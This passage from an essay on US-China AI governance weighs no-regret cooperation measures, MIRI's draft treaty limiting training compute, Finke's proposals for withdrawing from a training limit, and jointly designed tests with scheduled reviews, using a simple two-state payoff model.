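Most no-regret measures don't need a treaty. If training civil servants pays off however AI develops, a country can do it alone. International agreement helps only when the benefit depends on other countries taking part, as with a common format for reporting incidents. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend limiting the US-China talks to such measures. They propose a modest exchange of technical practice on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable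 AI, excluding export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Negotiators could do this without mentioning AGI, but they would not be addressing the largest dangers.

Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, writes in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 that nobody can yet know how far large models will go or whether they will lead to AGI, and that this uncertainty is an important reason for the two countries to talk. Li suggests that they notify each other of major incidents and jointly rehearse extreme scenarios. Two governments can rehearse their response to an AI system escaping without agreeing on how likely that is.

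### Draft treaties that assume a shared fear

Some researchers think these measures fall far short of what is needed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Its staff set out a treaty to prevent this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

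Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Its members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist.

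Under this ban, a government that doubts superintelligence is possible would give up better models for its hospitals and factories to prevent something it doesn't expect. It would lose nothing by banning only superintelligence, but this ban also covers much less capable models. DeepSeek-R1, an ordinary chatbot model by 2026 standards, took about four times the permitted amount of training.

Suppose the halt reduces each state's payoff by 4 instead of 1, while the loss is still 20 and the halt still prevents half of it. The action threshold rises to 4/(0.5 × 20) = 0.40, so even State A is indifferent. Scher and colleagues would object that extinction is far worse than a loss of 20. If the loss is 200, the threshold falls to 0.04, and State B should sign because its estimate is 0.05. But if State B also thinks that only one in ten rapid futures would end in extinction, and sees no other harm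 in them, its expected loss from a rapid future is back to 20 and it refuses.

Scher and colleagues give two reasons why governments that don't fear AI will escape control may still support a halt. First, a halt would also help against mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability. This widens the coalition, though those governments might prefer a less drastic remedy for each problem. Second, Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join as they come to understand the risks better, and they propose adding pressure through benefits for members and sanctions for holdouts. This pressure could work on a small state but not on the United States or China, which would be the founding members of the treaty's Executive Council and whose power the plan relies on to bring in everyone else.

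If one of the two signed despite its doubts, inspectors could still count its chips, because a chip count doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. The restrictions on research would be much weaker, because they rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, and a scientist who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to report a colleague.

China's leaders may not be doubters in this sense. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi calling for better measures to prevent loss of control, including early warning and emergency response. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. But the article did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. CNA finds that Chinese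 policymakers generally regard AI as powerful but governable. A government with that belief accepts the danger but doubts that a halt is needed, so it would probably accept emergency planning and reject the MIRI treaty.

Scher and colleagues also argue against waiting for a trigger, because inspectors will find it harder to verify a halt as chips spread and suppliers multiply, and AI that speeds up AI research could leave no time to arrange one. In the example, late action might then prevent much less than a fifth of the loss. Their plan, which builds up to the full treaty in stages, suggests a compromise. States could start by tracking chips, which is useful preparation for anyone who might later want a limit, and promise to adopt the limit only if a trigger is reached.

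### How to leave an agreement

Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have already signed an agreement to limit training, and asks how the limit should end. Finke also assumes that they consider AI about as dangerous as governments considered nuclear war in the 1960s, when President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and that they hold similar beliefs about the economic benefits of unrestricted AI. Finke thinks the assumption about danger is reasonable, partly because states willing to negotiate such a limit would probably share the fear. State B is a counterexample, since it was ready to sign in return for a payment.

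None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke examined sets conditions for deciding that its purpose has been achieved and it should end. Their exit provisions mostly cover states that want to leave early. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when development would be safe enough to resume. Finke also recommends letting states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

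Finke sets the notice period for withdrawal at four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to match the leaders, the signatories could leave in time to stay ahead. But the notice period gives more protection to a state that leaves than to those that remain. If a sceptical signatory with its data centres already built gives notice, the others have four months to respond to a rival that can start training as soon as the period ends.

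A doubting state would cause trouble well before then. The signatories in Finke's scenario can't switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. State B loses 0.5 by honouring an agreement without being paid, so it would comply only if its reputation were worth more than that. If a council of experts had to approve any increase in the limit, State B might also reject the council's view of the danger and regard its veto as a loss of sovereignty.

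Finke's ranking suggests how to adapt the treaty. When signatories share a strong fear, they should care most about whether a condition measures the risk accurately. Finke assumes that as the fear weakens, sovereignty, ease of checking and precedent matter more. These favour a short fixed term that ends in a vote, because everyone can easily check when the term ends and State B knows it can get out. But companies that expect the limit to lapse can use the time to prepare for a burst of training.

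### Joint tests and scheduled reviews

A fixed term is much more useful if the states learn something before they vote. Suppose A and B are deciding on the original policy, which has an action threshold of 0.10. They jointly design a test and agree that it has a 90% chance of giving an alarming result if progress will be rapid and a 10% chance otherwise.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the test | 0.40 | 0.05 |
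| After an alarming result | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| After a reassuring result | 0.07 | 0.006 |

Both states want the policy after an alarming result, and neither wants it after a reassuring one. A weaker test could still be enough for State B to support the policy, since it needs only a result slightly more than twice as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. State A needs stronger evidence to change its position, and would drop the policy only after a result six times as likely under slow progress as under rapid progress.

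A jointly designed test works only if the states agree on what the results would mean before they see them. If State A ran the test alone and announced an alarming result, State B could say that the test was badly designed or that State A had picked the worst of twenty results. Joint design makes both excuses harder to use. It might also protect secrets better than exchanging models would, since each government could run the same test on its own companies' systems while observers from the other checked the procedure.

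Even companies from the same country have found such arrangements difficult. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close to agreeing in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Governments might start with something smaller. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls for the two countries to establish a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. If they could agree on what a worrying result would look like, they would have settled much of the design of a joint test.

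The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, shows how scheduled reviews can turn evidence into policy. Governments agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals and to reassess the limits at least every four years in light of new science. By 1990 the evidence was worse and substitutes looked more practical, and governments agreed to phase the chemicals out completely. A government that doubted the danger in 1987 could sign the modest original treaty without conceding that a full phase-out would ever be needed.

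Four years would be much too long for AI. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 4,000-fold between two such reviews, compared with eightfold in one year. The states would also have to decide what happens if a review ends in deadlock. If the limit lapses, State B can end it by refusing to renew it, and if it continues, State A can keep it in force by refusing to end it. They may find it easier to agree on a default for each measure than on one rule for the whole treaty. Inspections and incident reports could continue unless both states want to stop them, and the limit on training could lapse unless both want to keep it.
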